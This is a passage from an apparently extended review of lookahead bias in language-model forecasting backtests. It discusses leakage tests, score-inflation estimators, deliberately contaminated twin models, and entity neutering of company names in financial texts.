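One possible remedy is to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it a little further, so that it forgets everything after a given date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues reply that its answers would look the same whether it had forgotten the facts or had only learned not to reveal them. Telling these apart requires looking inside the model and confirming that the information has gone. (They are sceptical of masking for a related reason, since GPT-4o could often identify the company behind a masked text.)

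They also object to a common robustness check. A study reports its main results from inside the training period, adds a small sample from after the cutoff, finds similar accuracy and concludes that memory played no part. The trouble is that a small sample would usually give this result even if memory had helped a lot. When the earlier sample is large, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is approximately

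√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy after the cutoff and n the number of questions after it. With an accuracy of 60 percent and 17 monthly observations, as in several of their own series, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. Accuracy inside the training period would have to be about 30 points higher for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 600 questions. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that a post-cutoff sample large enough to be informative should be the main analysis, and that a smaller one cannot vouch for anything.

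This objection is sound, but it concerns sample size. It does not imply that comparing the two periods is useless when questions are plentiful. (The comparison then runs into the problem of recency, which no sample size cures.)

### Testing only on what the model cannot know

Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating forecasts only on events after the training cutoff, or using models whose training text stops before the period of interest. The strictest version is to collect forecasts in real time, as Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) did in *ChatMacro*, a San Francisco Fed study. They found ChatGPT's real-time forecasts of US inflation largely inaccurate and stale, but when they prompted the model to answer as of past dates, its forecasts were about as good as standard benchmarks. Leakage would explain the difference. But the staleness also suggests that the model lacked recent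 data, which would harm live forecasts even if the backtest had no leakage.

ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs live tests regularly, with both models and people answering the questions. Paleka and colleagues found fewer obvious signs of leakage in it than in other benchmarks, but they question what it measures. In the set they describe, 2,027 of the 6,402 questions came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The rest were generated from a few templates, and half of all the questions came from a single database of armed conflict. A typical conflict question asks whether a country will have more of some kind of violent event over 30 days than its recent average. A model that extrapolates such series well may not be good at forecasting elections.

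A model can also copy forecasts on live questions. ForecastBench uses the human crowd's forecast as its standard, and a model with a search tool could look up the market price and repeat it. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a model improves on the crowd's forecast, which the evaluator can then give to the model.

The supply of usable questions is also limited. Developers now release models closer to their training cutoffs and replace them sooner, which shortens the period between cutoff and present from which questions can be drawn. Paleka and colleagues warn that backtesting might become impossible if developers began to update models continuously. Prediction markets produce many questions, but some are trivial, such as whether the person asking will lift weights today.

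A less obvious drawback of a short window is that one event may decide many questions at once. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins, and a version of their example using Brier scores shows the same problem. If an election has two equally likely results, one may make every question in a set two-thirds likely to resolve "yes" and the other may make every question one-third likely. The best forecast is then 50 percent on every question, which scores 0.25. A model that assumes the first result and forecasts 67 percent throughout will average 0.22 if it is right and 0.33 if it is wrong. Its expected score is worse, but it still beats the 50 percent forecast half the time. With dozens of models in the ranking, the winner is quite likely to be one that made such an assumption. Testing over several separate periods would address this, but it takes time.

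Some problems remain even when every question resolved after the cutoff. One is that the way questions were selected can give away their answers, as with the question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8 percent of Halawi and colleagues' question set and at least 10 percent of the PROPHET benchmark. The solution is to include a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed any of its possible answers by now.

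Questions written afterwards from news reports have a worse version of this problem, because newspapers report what happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would think to ask that in advance, so a model can guess "yes". To measure how much such clues help, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from a news-based set, without giving it any news. It then answered up to 80 percent of the later four-option questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

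Search engines can reveal later events even when they return only old pages, because their ranking reflects what people now find important. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned prominent results about US politics, although the date became strongly linked to US politics only with the events of January 2021.

Evaluators also cannot simply compare Brier scores across periods. A forecaster who knows only the base rate will average 0.0475 on events that happen 5 percent of the time and 0.25 on events that happen half the time. If the mix of questions changes at the cutoff, the average score will change too, even if the model has memorised no outcomes.

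### Does the argument rule out measurement?

The proof shows that a model's outputs alone cannot reveal what a model trained only on earlier text would have forecast. It assumes nothing about how the two models are related. Lopez-Lira and colleagues say that the result holds when no further assumptions are made, and they accept that inspecting a model's internals or collecting a large post-cutoff sample could help.

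Economists have long dealt with problems of this form. They can't separate supply from demand using prices and quantities alone, but they can estimate demand if they also know of something that shifts only supply, such as the weather at harvest. They need information from outside the price and quantity data, and a reason to believe that it bears on only one side of the problem.

Crane and colleagues ran a similar test. They told Claude to estimate GDP growth in a quarter without using data from later quarters, then calculated the surprise in the next quarter, meaning actual growth minus what professional forecasters had predicted. An estimate that used no later data should be unrelated to that surprise. In the data since 1990, with controls for past and expected growth, Claude's estimate was about 0.16 points higher when the surprise was one percentage point higher. Crane and colleagues call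 the result preliminary, and it is fragile, since it disappears if they drop the controls or pool all the years from 1960. The test also assumes that professionals' errors are nearly unpredictable. Still, it provides evidence of lookahead bias that the forecasts alone could not have provided.

Other studies use different information. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, whose training text ends earlier. It also builds a portfolio from the currency returns that the model has memorised and uses it as a benchmark for the model's forecasts. Gao and colleagues assume that memory adds a term γLε to the forecast, where L is the strength of the memory, ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, and γ is the extent to which memory affects the forecast. If this assumption is roughly right, the bias can be tested. Zhang and Stadie argue that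 the score can also be corrected, given a trustworthy outside reference.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also rely on an assumption of this kind. When they call it safe to extract names from old articles, they assume that the actual model and the model trained on earlier text would give the same list. No one could establish that from outputs alone either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues accept it because it is plausible, and someone might just as reasonably accept that the two models would agree about an obscure company's routine announcement.

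For the same reason, their statement that a model's outputs carry "zero information" about the desired forecast is too strong. The proof shows that no answer is impossible, not that all answers are equally likely. Two models with the same design and mostly the same training text will probably agree on most questions, so one model's answer is some evidence of what the other's would be. The strength of that evidence depends on how strongly the actual model has memorised the outcome, and for Kodak in 2020 the evidence is probably very weak.

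The argument is most persuasive for single forecasts. Suppose an outside reference showed that memory improved a model's average score by 0.03 over a thousand questions. An evaluator could then correct the average, which is enough for ranking forecasting systems, but would still not know which of the thousand answers the model would have given without memory. A historian who wants to know what a well-informed reader would have made of the Kodak headline on 28 July 2020 needs the individual answer.

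## The case that the bias can be measured and corrected

Correcting a model's average score requires an estimate of how much memory improved it, a quantity called score inflation. Zhang and Stadie begin by splitting the model's loss, here its Brier score, into two parts:

observed loss = honest loss − leakage

The honest loss is the loss the same model would have had using only legitimate information. Leakage is the reduction in loss due to memorised outcomes. It is zero for questions that resolved after the training cutoff, since the model cannot have memorised those outcomes. Zhang and Stadie assume that it is zero or positive for earlier questions. They assume nothing about how the honest loss changes over time, so it may well be lower near the cutoff, where the model has more background knowledge. Score inflation is the average leakage over the earlier questions.

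### What the scores leave open

Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff. Without memorised outcomes, it might still have scored 0.15, or it might have scored 0.25, in which case memory lowered its score by 0.10. The scores alone don't rule out even a score of 1 without memory, the worst possible, in which case memory lowered it by 0.85.

Zhang and Stadie prove that this holds in general. Under their assumptions, every amount of score inflation from zero to one minus the average observed loss fits the data equally well. More questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely but would not show how to divide it. Scores from after the cutoff do not help either, because the honest loss could have followed any course before the cutoff.

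The upper end of the interval is unrealistic, because few evaluators would expect a leading model without its memory to do much worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 percent. If its loss without memory was at most 0.25, score inflation in the example is at most 0.10. That is still more than twice the gap of about 0.04 between the scores of the best model and the market prices on Tao and colleagues' September 2026 questions, so the uncertainty is large enough to change a ranking.

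### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

To test the usual before-and-after check for contamination, Zhang and Stadie collected 1,646 questions from ForecastBench that resolved between July 2024 and July 2026. The questions all came originally from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and each included the crowd's forecast, recorded before the answer was known. They scored a model by how much its Brier score improved on the crowd's for the same question, which partly adjusts for differences in difficulty.

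For each of five models, the questions that resolved at least 30 days after the cutoff published by its developer were divided into an earlier and a later half. If the published cutoffs are right, each model should do about equally well on both halves. But GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, and each difference was statistically significant.

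Only MiniMax-M3 passed, with a difference of 0.017. It also had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered the shortest period, from March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie restricted the questions for all five models to that period, the differences fell to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The difference seems to depend mainly on the length of the period, since over a longer period a model's knowledge has more time to go out of date between the two halves.

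They also take the result as support for the stated cutoffs, which is less convincing. If GPT-5's training text ran a few months past its stated cutoff of September 2024, memory would have improved its scores early in its long period. Questions from March 2026 onwards would still be unaffected, so the gap would disappear there, just as it would if recency were the cause. The shorter period also had only about 335 questions in each half, too few to rule out a difference of 0.04 for any of the models.

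The check can also miss contamination. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found that a drop in scores after the cutoff depends heavily on how the questions are written. LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, was known for a clear drop, but it disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems, even though the tested models had had the same opportunity to memorise the originals. A steady score across the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a backtest is uncontaminated.

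### How much a partial memory is worth

In the formula for faint memories, P = (1 − w)H + wY, a memory of strength w pulls the honest forecast H towards the outcome Y and multiplies the honest Brier score by (1 − w)². Write b₀ for that honest score, (H − Y)². The inflation on the question is then

b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ · w(2 − w)

A forecast of 0.3 made without memory of the outcome has a Brier score of 0.49 if the event happened. Remembering the outcome could lower that score by at most 0.49, to zero.

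| Strength of memory, w | Forecast | Brier score | Inflation | Share of the gain from full recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.490 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.276 | 0.214 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.123 | 0.368 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.031 | 0.459 | 94% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.490 | 100% |

At w = 0.5, the model gives the event only a 65 percent chance, which hardly looks like recall, but it already gets three-quarters of the gain.

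The other factor, b₀, depends on how wrong the honest forecast would have been. If the honest forecast for an event that happened would have been 90 percent, perfect recall improves the score by only 0.01. If it would have been 10 percent, perfect recall improves the score by 0.81. The share of outcomes that a model has memorised is therefore a poor guide to the damage to the score. Suppose it has fully memorised 10 percent of the outcomes in a backtest, all of them events that happened. The average score improves by 0.001 if the honest forecasts for those events would all have been 90 percent, and by 0.081 if they would all have been 10 percent. Zhang and Stadie conclude that leakage matters most for outcomes that surprised people at the time and then received heavy coverage, as Kodak's surge did.

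The extra reward for partial memory occurs only with squared errors. In a programming test, for example, a model either solves a problem or fails. If it would solve a problem without memorisation with probability p₀, and it reproduces a memorised solution with probability w, its expected gain from memory is w(1 − p₀), so halving w halves the gain.

### A jump at the cutoff

To estimate score inflation, an evaluator needs to know what a model's loss before the cutoff would have been without memorised outcomes. One way to estimate this is to compare questions that resolved just before the cutoff with questions that resolved just after it. The model's general knowledge of the world thins over weeks and months, whereas memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. If the average loss is 0.17 just before the cutoff and 0.21 just after it, the jump of 0.04 is the leakage at that point. Economists call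 this design regression discontinuity.

Measuring the bias from the jump in loss at the training cutoff assumes that, without memorised outcomes, the loss would change smoothly through that date. The assumption fails if the mix of questions changes abruptly at the cutoff, for instance because a platform adds questions on a new subject. The evaluator also needs the exact cutoff date, and developers usually give only the month.

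Even when the assumption holds, the jump may understate leakage. Reports of an event take time to accumulate, so a model may have barely memorised the outcomes from its last weeks of training text. Some questions are also practically settled before they resolve, such as who will win an election when the polls are decisive. A model can legitimately do well on such questions just after the cutoff, which makes the jump smaller.

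Another limitation is that the jump measures leakage only at the cutoff, while an evaluator usually wants the average over the whole backtest. Estimating that average requires fitting a curve to the losses after the cutoff, which leakage does not affect, and extending it backwards. Zhang and Stadie tried this on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Their correction to the share of problems solved by one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on the curve and period they used, so an evaluator could not tell whether to lower or raise the score.

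### A comparison with a clean model

The alternative reference is a clean model, meaning one that cannot have memorised any of the outcomes. Suppose the audited model's average loss rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.22 after it, while the clean model's rises from 0.20 to 0.23 on the same questions. The clean model's increase of 0.03 must come from recency or from the questions. The audited model's increase is 0.04 larger, which is the score inflation. Adding this to 0.15 gives a corrected pre-cutoff loss of 0.19. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

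The clean model may be a worse forecaster overall, since only the changes matter. But its performance has to change between the two periods by the same amount as the audited model's would without leakage. This condition is demanding because a clean model normally needs an earlier cutoff, so its knowledge is already out of date for questions on which the audited model is still well informed. A weak clean model may hardly decline, because it had little relevant knowledge to lose, and the comparison would then count the audited model's more recent knowledge as leakage. If the clean model instead declines faster than the audited one, the comparison would conceal leakage.

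Zhang and Stadie suggest checking whether the two models' performance declines in parallel on questions from after both cutoffs. This can expose a bad match, but it cannot confirm a good one for the earlier period, because nobody observes what the audited model's loss would have been then without memorisation. The correction therefore has to rest on some untested assumption, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues' proof implies. Whether to use it depends on whether that assumption is more believable than the uncorrected score.

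Gao and colleagues use another reference, how strongly a model recalls each outcome. They find no relation between recall and forecasting performance in the 2024 headlines, where the model had no outcomes to recall. Zhang and Stadie also put each question to a model in several wordings and look for the pattern of errors that a partial memory would leave. But a model's overconfidence can hide that pattern, and perfect recall removes it. On real questions, the method fails a stability check they set in advance. They recommend it only for detecting leakage, not for measuring how much there is.

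### Planting outcomes in twin models

Zhang and Stadie deliberately contaminated a model so that they could test their estimators against a known right answer. They trained two copies of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on about 95 million more tokens, mostly Wikipedia text mixed with artificial articles about ForecastBench questions. The articles for one copy stated the real outcomes, and the other copy was trained on the same articles with the outcomes removed. They checked the articles with another language model, which had to be able to answer each question from the full article but not from the edited one.

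The experiment used 988 questions on which the original model was not already confidently right. Zhang and Stadie randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its articles. Score inflation is the difference between the two models' Brier scores. It was −0.003 with no copies, which is indistinguishable from zero, about 0.01 with one copy, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. The result resembles the one for the Hubble models, but this experiment used real forecasting questions.

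The copy that never saw the outcomes also improved, with a Brier score 0.036 better than the original model's on the topics of the articles. Background knowledge improved the forecasts nearly as much as sixteen articles that stated the answer, so an evaluator could easily mistake the effect of more recent knowledge for leakage.

Zhang and Stadie also used the twins to test the rule b₀ · w(2 − w). They estimated w from how far the contaminated model's forecasts had moved towards the outcomes, and found values between 0.23 and 0.42. They sorted the questions into five groups by the clean copy's error and predicted the inflation in each. With 64 articles, the observed inflation rose from 0.010 in the group with the smallest errors to 0.128 in the group with the largest. Seven of the ten predictions, one for each group at each of two doses, fell within the margin of error. The rule predicted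 too much inflation for the group with the largest errors, because memory had less influence on those forecasts.

This test favours the rule more than it appears to, because the twin had the most room to do better, even by chance, where the clean copy was most wrong. Zhang and Stadie therefore also sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand. With 64 articles, the inflation was 0.068 in both the least uncertain and middle thirds, and 0.053 in the most uncertain third, for which the rule had predicted 0.127. They consider the rule's main conclusion intact, but the result suggests that an auditor can't identify the most vulnerable questions in advance by looking for uncertain ones.

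The twins also allowed a realistic test of the jump. All the planted outcomes came from before April 2026, so that month served as the cutoff. The jump at the cutoff was 0.052 in the contaminated copy and 0.012 in the clean copy, while a test at a date 120 days earlier found no jump. An auditor who didn't know about the planted articles would have detected the contamination and dated it correctly.

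However, the jump was more than twice the true average inflation, which was 0.024. It was too large because 83 percent of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the contaminated copy more inclined to answer "no" to everything and lowered its probabilities by about nine percentage points. This barely worsened the Brier score on the earlier questions, where few answers were "yes", but worsened it by 0.028 on the later ones, where 35 percent were. The jump therefore combined better scores before the cutoff with worse scores after it, and an evaluator who used it to correct the backtest would have overcorrected.

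Zhang and Stadie expect this side effect to be smaller in ordinary training, where reports of outcomes are more varied. But they tested only one base model, and they adjusted a small set of added weights instead of training a model from scratch. The twins show that the method can find heavy, concentrated contamination, but they are weaker evidence of how accurately it measures contamination from ordinary training.

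### Results for models in use

Zhang and Stadie then audited models with unknown contamination. They first looked for jumps in DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using two models with slightly later cutoffs for comparison. None of the four showed a significant jump at its own cutoff.

Next they compared five models with GPT-5 on questions from before and after July 2025. They had chosen GPT-5 in advance because it performed similarly on clean questions to Qwen3.5, their main target. The last column of the table gives the smallest effect that each comparison could detect with 80 percent probability.

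| Model | Gap before comparison | Gap after comparison | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | +0.060 | +0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | +0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | +0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

All five models did better on the older questions, although only MiniMax-M3's gap was significant. After comparison with GPT-5, the clean model, no gap was significantly positive. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training text ends in 2021, the estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055, as they would expect if the comparison model were too weak.

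They write that the audit clears these five models but could not detect small effects. That limit is important because only two of the five comparisons could reliably have detected an effect smaller than 0.052, the jump in the deliberately contaminated twin. The two significantly negative estimates, for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, suggest that comparison with GPT-5 subtracts too much, which could hide leakage.

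The choice of July 2025 as the dividing date also limits what the test could find. The stated cutoffs of Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M3 are in 2026, so these models could have memorised outcomes from both sides of that date. If memory helped equally on both sides, the comparison would not detect it, as Zhang and Stadie acknowledge. The results for these two models are evidence against a large difference in leakage between the periods, but they do not show how much leakage there was overall.

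ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models submitted before the questions resolved, so they cannot contain leakage. Zhang and Stadie later asked GPT-5.5 the same questions and subtracted the real-time scores of two older OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, from its scores. The one positive finding was that GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger before its stated cutoff of December 2025 than after it (95 percent confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

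This is fairly good evidence that GPT-5.5's memory improved its scores. The estimate was also significant with a shorter period around the cutoff (0.087) and a longer one (0.061). When Zhang and Stadie measured the drift in the models' relative performance after the cutoff and adjusted for it, the jump fell only to 0.074.

But the main estimate depends on just 60 questions from before the cutoff. The method also produced false alarms, including a significant jump of 0.030 in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 had no cutoff. Across all tests at dates without a cutoff, the largest jump in either direction was 0.048, which is well below 0.078 but not negligible. Moving the assumed cutoff back by 60 days made the jump disappear, although a real cutoff in December should still have produced one of about 0.042. Only 18 questions came before that earlier date, so the discrepancy may not mean much.

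GPT-5.5 had shown no significant jump in the comparison with models from other developers, where the estimate was 0.034. Zhang and Stadie point out that those models had cutoffs in January 2026 and could have memorised many of the same outcomes, which would hide part of the effect. The archived forecasts are therefore a better reference, but models may answer differently in a live competition than in a later experiment with another prompt. This would bias the estimate only if the difference changed around the cutoff.

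An evaluator cannot work out from the 0.078 alone how much to add to GPT-5.5's backtest score, because that figure, as with the twins, may include worse performance after the cutoff as well as better performance before it.

The same approach worked on older models with LiveCodeBench, where contamination was already well documented. GPT-4o solved 9 percentage points more of the problems from before its cutoff than the comparison predicted, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 9.5 points more. Neither model showed a significant jump at the other dates tested. But when Zhang and Stadie extended the test to four newer models, GPT-5 had a significant jump of 12 points in the wrong direction, which memory cannot explain. The comparison models had improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, so the assumption of parallel change was false. If the assumption had failed in the other direction, the result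 would have looked like leakage.

So far, the case for measurement is stronger than the case for correction. Zhang and Stadie report their findings on deployed models as changes at a date, without converting any of them into a corrected score. They also recommend testing on future events wherever possible, and such tests need no correction.

### Leakage as a sampling problem

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, propose a more general framework for economists. They treat the language model as a black box and ask what must be true for a researcher to trust a result based on its output. Their answer depends on whether the researcher uses the model to predict an outcome from a text, such as a share price from a headline, or to measure something in the text itself, such as the topic of a bill in Congress.

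For prediction, they require "no training leakage". Let ℓ be the model's loss on a text. Let q be the probability of the text's actual status in the training data, meaning whether it was included or left out, and let q′ be the same probability once we know that the researcher's sample contains the text. The condition is that

(q′/q − 1) · ℓ

averages to zero over the texts in the researcher's sample. The first factor is zero when knowing that a text is in the sample says nothing about whether the model trained on it. If texts in the sample are more likely than others to be in the training data, and the model does unusually well on them, its average loss will be too low. Ludwig and colleagues compare this to omitted-variable bias, in which a regression credits one factor with the effect of another that the researcher left out. Here the missing variable is what the model trained on.

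The simplest way to meet the condition is to use a model whose weights were public before the documents in the sample existed. Ludwig and colleagues advise against closed models for prediction because the developers do not disclose the training data and may keep updating the models. They also consider it safe to use confidential documents that never entered a public collection, or to draw a random sample from a known collection.

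A random sample meets their condition because the selection doesn't depend on the training data. But the result describes the model's performance on the collection the sample was drawn from, including any outcomes the model has memorised. Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 headlines at random from 2012 to 2023 and gives them to Llama-3.3-70B. The average loss will be a good estimate of Llama's loss on all the headlines from those years, but it won't show how well Llama would have forecast at the time or would forecast next year. A backtest is meant to measure forecasts made without knowledge of the outcome, and no sampling method can get those from a model that has memorised the outcomes.

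A bank's confidential memo from 2007 may be absent from every training set, yet the model may know from newspapers that the bank failed in 2008. Ludwig and colleagues define leakage by whether the text itself was in the training data. Zhang and Stadie use a broader definition that fits backtests better, based on whether any later text carried information about the outcome.

Ludwig and colleagues tested GPT-4o for leakage on 10,000 bills introduced in Congress between 1973 and 2016. Only 7.4 percent of the bills passed the House and 6.0 percent the Senate, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6 and 94.0 percent of the time. Given only a bill's description, GPT-4o was right less often, 91.2 percent of the time for the House and 92.5 percent for the Senate. Ludwig and colleagues consider these predictions accurate and attribute them to training on the bills, but accuracy below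 that of always predicting failure is not evidence of memory or skill.

A better test gave GPT-4o the first half of each description and asked for the rest. It reproduced 344 descriptions exactly and completed 60 of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019 word for word. This is strong evidence that the model trained on some of these texts, but it does not show that the model memorised whether the bills passed or how the share prices moved next.

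### What a validation sample can repair

Ludwig and colleagues recommend that researchers who use a language model for measurement also use a validation sample, a small random set of the texts that people have labelled by hand. Suppose a model classifies thousands of bills by topic, and by its labels Democrats' bills are 8 percentage points more likely than Republicans' to concern health. The model may have misclassified the two parties' bills in different ways. If its labels overstate the difference between the parties by 3 points compared with the hand labels in the validation sample, the corrected estimate is 8 − 3 = 5 points.

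To correct a regression, the researcher regresses the model's errors on the same explanatory variables and subtracts the resulting coefficients from the original ones. Ludwig and colleagues tested this in simulations with samples of 5,000 bills, of which 250 had human labels. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased, while the corrected ones were close to unbiased and more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

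This partly answers Lopez-Lira and colleagues' worry about sentiment in old news. If knowledge of the 2008 crisis makes a model classify housing articles from 2007 too negatively, researchers can use a validation sample to find the error and correct the average. This works only if the people who label the articles don't make the same mistake, and they know about the crisis too. Labels that readers assigned in 2007 would be the safest reference.

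A validation sample of this kind cannot repair a leaked forecast. It compares the model's answers with the truth, which the evaluator in a backtest already has for every question. A model that has memorised the outcomes will match them closely, so the comparison will show small errors and suggest that little correction is needed. The evaluator would instead need a sample of forecasts that the same model made without access to later facts.

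## The case for blocking a trained model's access to later facts

The most direct way to keep later facts out of a model's forecasts is to stop an already trained model from using what it has memorised about them. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, offer a low-cost method of this kind as an alternative to training a leading model from scratch on earlier text. They think this training is probably too expensive to do just for backtests, and perhaps impossible, because leading models learn from trillions of tokens and much of that text is recent.

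An evaluator can change the text the model reads, so that it no longer leads to the memorised outcome, or change the computation that turns the text into an answer. Changing the text works with any model, but changing the computation requires access to the model's weights, or at least to the scores it gives to possible next words, which rules out many commercial models.

### Entity neutering

The simplest kind of masking replaces names with placeholders such as "FIRM_1". In 2025, Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic proposed a more thorough version they call entity neutering. A language model masks the terms that point to the company, then paraphrases the text. A second, independent model then tries to name the company, and the process repeats until it fails.

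Deleting "Kodak" from "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients" would do little to hide the company, since few others fit the rest of the headline. After several rounds of removing identifying details, the headline might read "A company's shares rise sharply after it obtains a loan to make a new product". A model probably couldn't connect this with Kodak. The headline is still good news, but it no longer mentions the pandemic, which was the main reason to expect demand for the product.

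Mullins and his co-authors tried the method on more than 500,000 financial news articles. After the texts were neutered, ChatGPT and other models named the right company no more often than chance. For articles the models failed to identify, the sentiment of the original and neutered texts agreed more than 90 percent of the time, and the two versions predicted share returns about equally well.

They treat the difference in predictive power between the two versions as an upper bound on lookahead bias. Neutering removes some useful information as well as the help that the model got from memory, so the difference should be at least as large as that help.

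Comparing forecasts from the original and neutered text can understate the bias from memory in two ways. If the neutered text still prompts the model to recall part of the outcome, that part affects both forecasts and doesn't show up in the difference between them. Removing a name can also improve a forecast for reasons unrelated to memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that anonymised headlines predicted returns better than the originals even inside the training period, apparently because general impressions of a company distract the model. If distraction makes forecasts from the original text worse while memory makes them better, the two versions could score the same even though memory biases the original forecasts.

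The December survey *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Wu, Engelberg and others, 2026) presents neutering and models trained only on earlier text as complementary strategies. It says that how much the bias matters is an empirical question for each application, and that answering it requires a benchmark free of lookahead bias. Neutered text can provide that benchmark only if the neutering has worked.

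### Recovering the company behind the mask

Lopez-Lira and colleagues used entity neutering to mask the names, numbers, places and dates in an earnings call, the conference in which a company's managers discuss its results with investors. They then asked GPT-4o which company and period the call came from, and it correctly answered Ethan Allen, a furniture company, and the first quarter of 2018.

The remaining language contains quite a few clues, although the paper describes it as generic. The speaker mentions separate wholesale and retail backlogs, design centres, a large order that the customer asked the company to hold back, and a recent change in tax law. An analyst who followed furniture companies might have named the firm too. The stopping rule of entity neutering also required another round for this text, at least if the backtest was to use GPT-4o.

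The example is not a fluke. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified the company in every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. For Apple, it also got the quarter and year right 93.2 percent of the time. Ye (2026), in *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, gave models three anonymised extracts from a company's official filings and asked them to name the company without a list of candidates. *Anonymization and Information Loss* tested whether GPT-4o-mini could identify companies after three kinds of masking.

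| Text | Masking | Model | Companies identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls, 1,831 companies | Small name-recognition program | GPT-4o-mini | 82.2% |
| The same calls | Larger name-recognition program | GPT-4o-mini | 57.4% |
| The same calls | Language model with prompts based on entity neutering | GPT-4o-mini | 19.3% |
| Filings, 19 companies | Identifiers replaced, dates and figures kept | Qwen | 65.6% |
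| The same filings | Identifiers replaced, dates and figures kept | DeepSeek | 79.2% |
| Earnings calls, seven large technology companies | Entity neutering | GPT-4o | Above 85% for each |

Much of the variation probably comes from how famous the companies are and how much the masking leaves in place. Ye kept the dates and figures, so a model could identify a company from its revenue. The seven technology companies are among the most heavily covered in the world. The 19.3 percent figure better represents large and medium-sized American companies, though GPT-4o-mini is also worse at guessing than GPT-4o.

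The calls in the first three rows took place after GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff, so the model could not have memorised them. It recognised the companies from what it knew about their businesses. An evaluator therefore can't assume that masking will hide a company's identity just because the document never appeared in the training text.

Identifying a company is not the same as using its future. *Anonymization and Information Loss* concludes that recognition rates are a poor proxy for leakage, and a model may know whose call it is reading without remembering what the shares did next. (When Ye restored the names, neither model searched more for evidence about the company whose later revenue it remembered better.)

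A model's failure to identify the company doesn't prove that the text is safe, because, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out, the model may draw on what it memorised about an industry or the whole economy. For example, if a model works out that an article about an unnamed airline dates from February 2020, it can predict the collapse in the airline's shares without the name.

### What masking takes from an honest forecaster

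An analyst in 2020 knew that Kodak was a camera company with no recent record in pharmaceuticals, and would have used that fact. Masking removes that fact along with the memory of the surge. *Anonymization and Information Loss* gives the example of a company that reports annual income of $10 million, which would be a terrible result for Apple but an excellent one for a company that had never made a profit. If the masking removes both the name and the number, the sentence no longer contains enough information to judge whether the news is good.

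*Anonymization and Information Loss* measured the damage from masking on 7,382 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024, all after the cutoff of the models it tested. The models could not have memorised the outcomes, so any loss of accuracy must come from the missing information. GPT-4o-mini rated the sentiment of each call before and after masking, and a regression related the ratings to the company's share return on the day of the call, adjusted for the returns of similar companies.

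A one-standard-deviation rise in the sentiment of the original text was associated with a return about 2.49 percentage points higher. This figure fell to 2.33 with the larger name-recognition program and to 2.44 with the language model. The regression's R², the share of the variation in returns it explained, fell from 0.132 to 0.124 with the larger program.

These losses are small, about 6 percent for the program and 2 percent for the language model. *Anonymization and Information Loss* puts more weight on a regression that includes both ratings at once, where the coefficient on the program's masked rating falls from 2.33 to 0.78. It calls this a 67 percent loss of information. That seems too strong, because the two ratings are highly correlated and the masked rating's coefficient reflects only what the original doesn't already provide. A researcher who uses masked text has only the masked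 rating, and it works nearly as well as the original.

On this reading, the results are more consistent with those of Mullins and his co-authors than their opposing conclusions suggest. The language model also concealed the companies best, even though it recognised fewer names and numbers than either program, so what is removed probably matters more than how much.

The loss was larger when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o-mini. Masking by the larger program then cut the coefficient from 2.53 to 2.01, about 20 percent, perhaps because a stronger model makes more use of the details. Removing numbers or the names of companies and people weakened the forecasts most, while removing places made little difference. Masking also changed the ratings most for calls with a lot of vague or cautious language, where a concrete figure might have made the meaning clear.

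Removing names, numbers and other such details takes even more out of news headlines. These details make up 38 percent of the average headline, compared with 16 percent of an earnings call.

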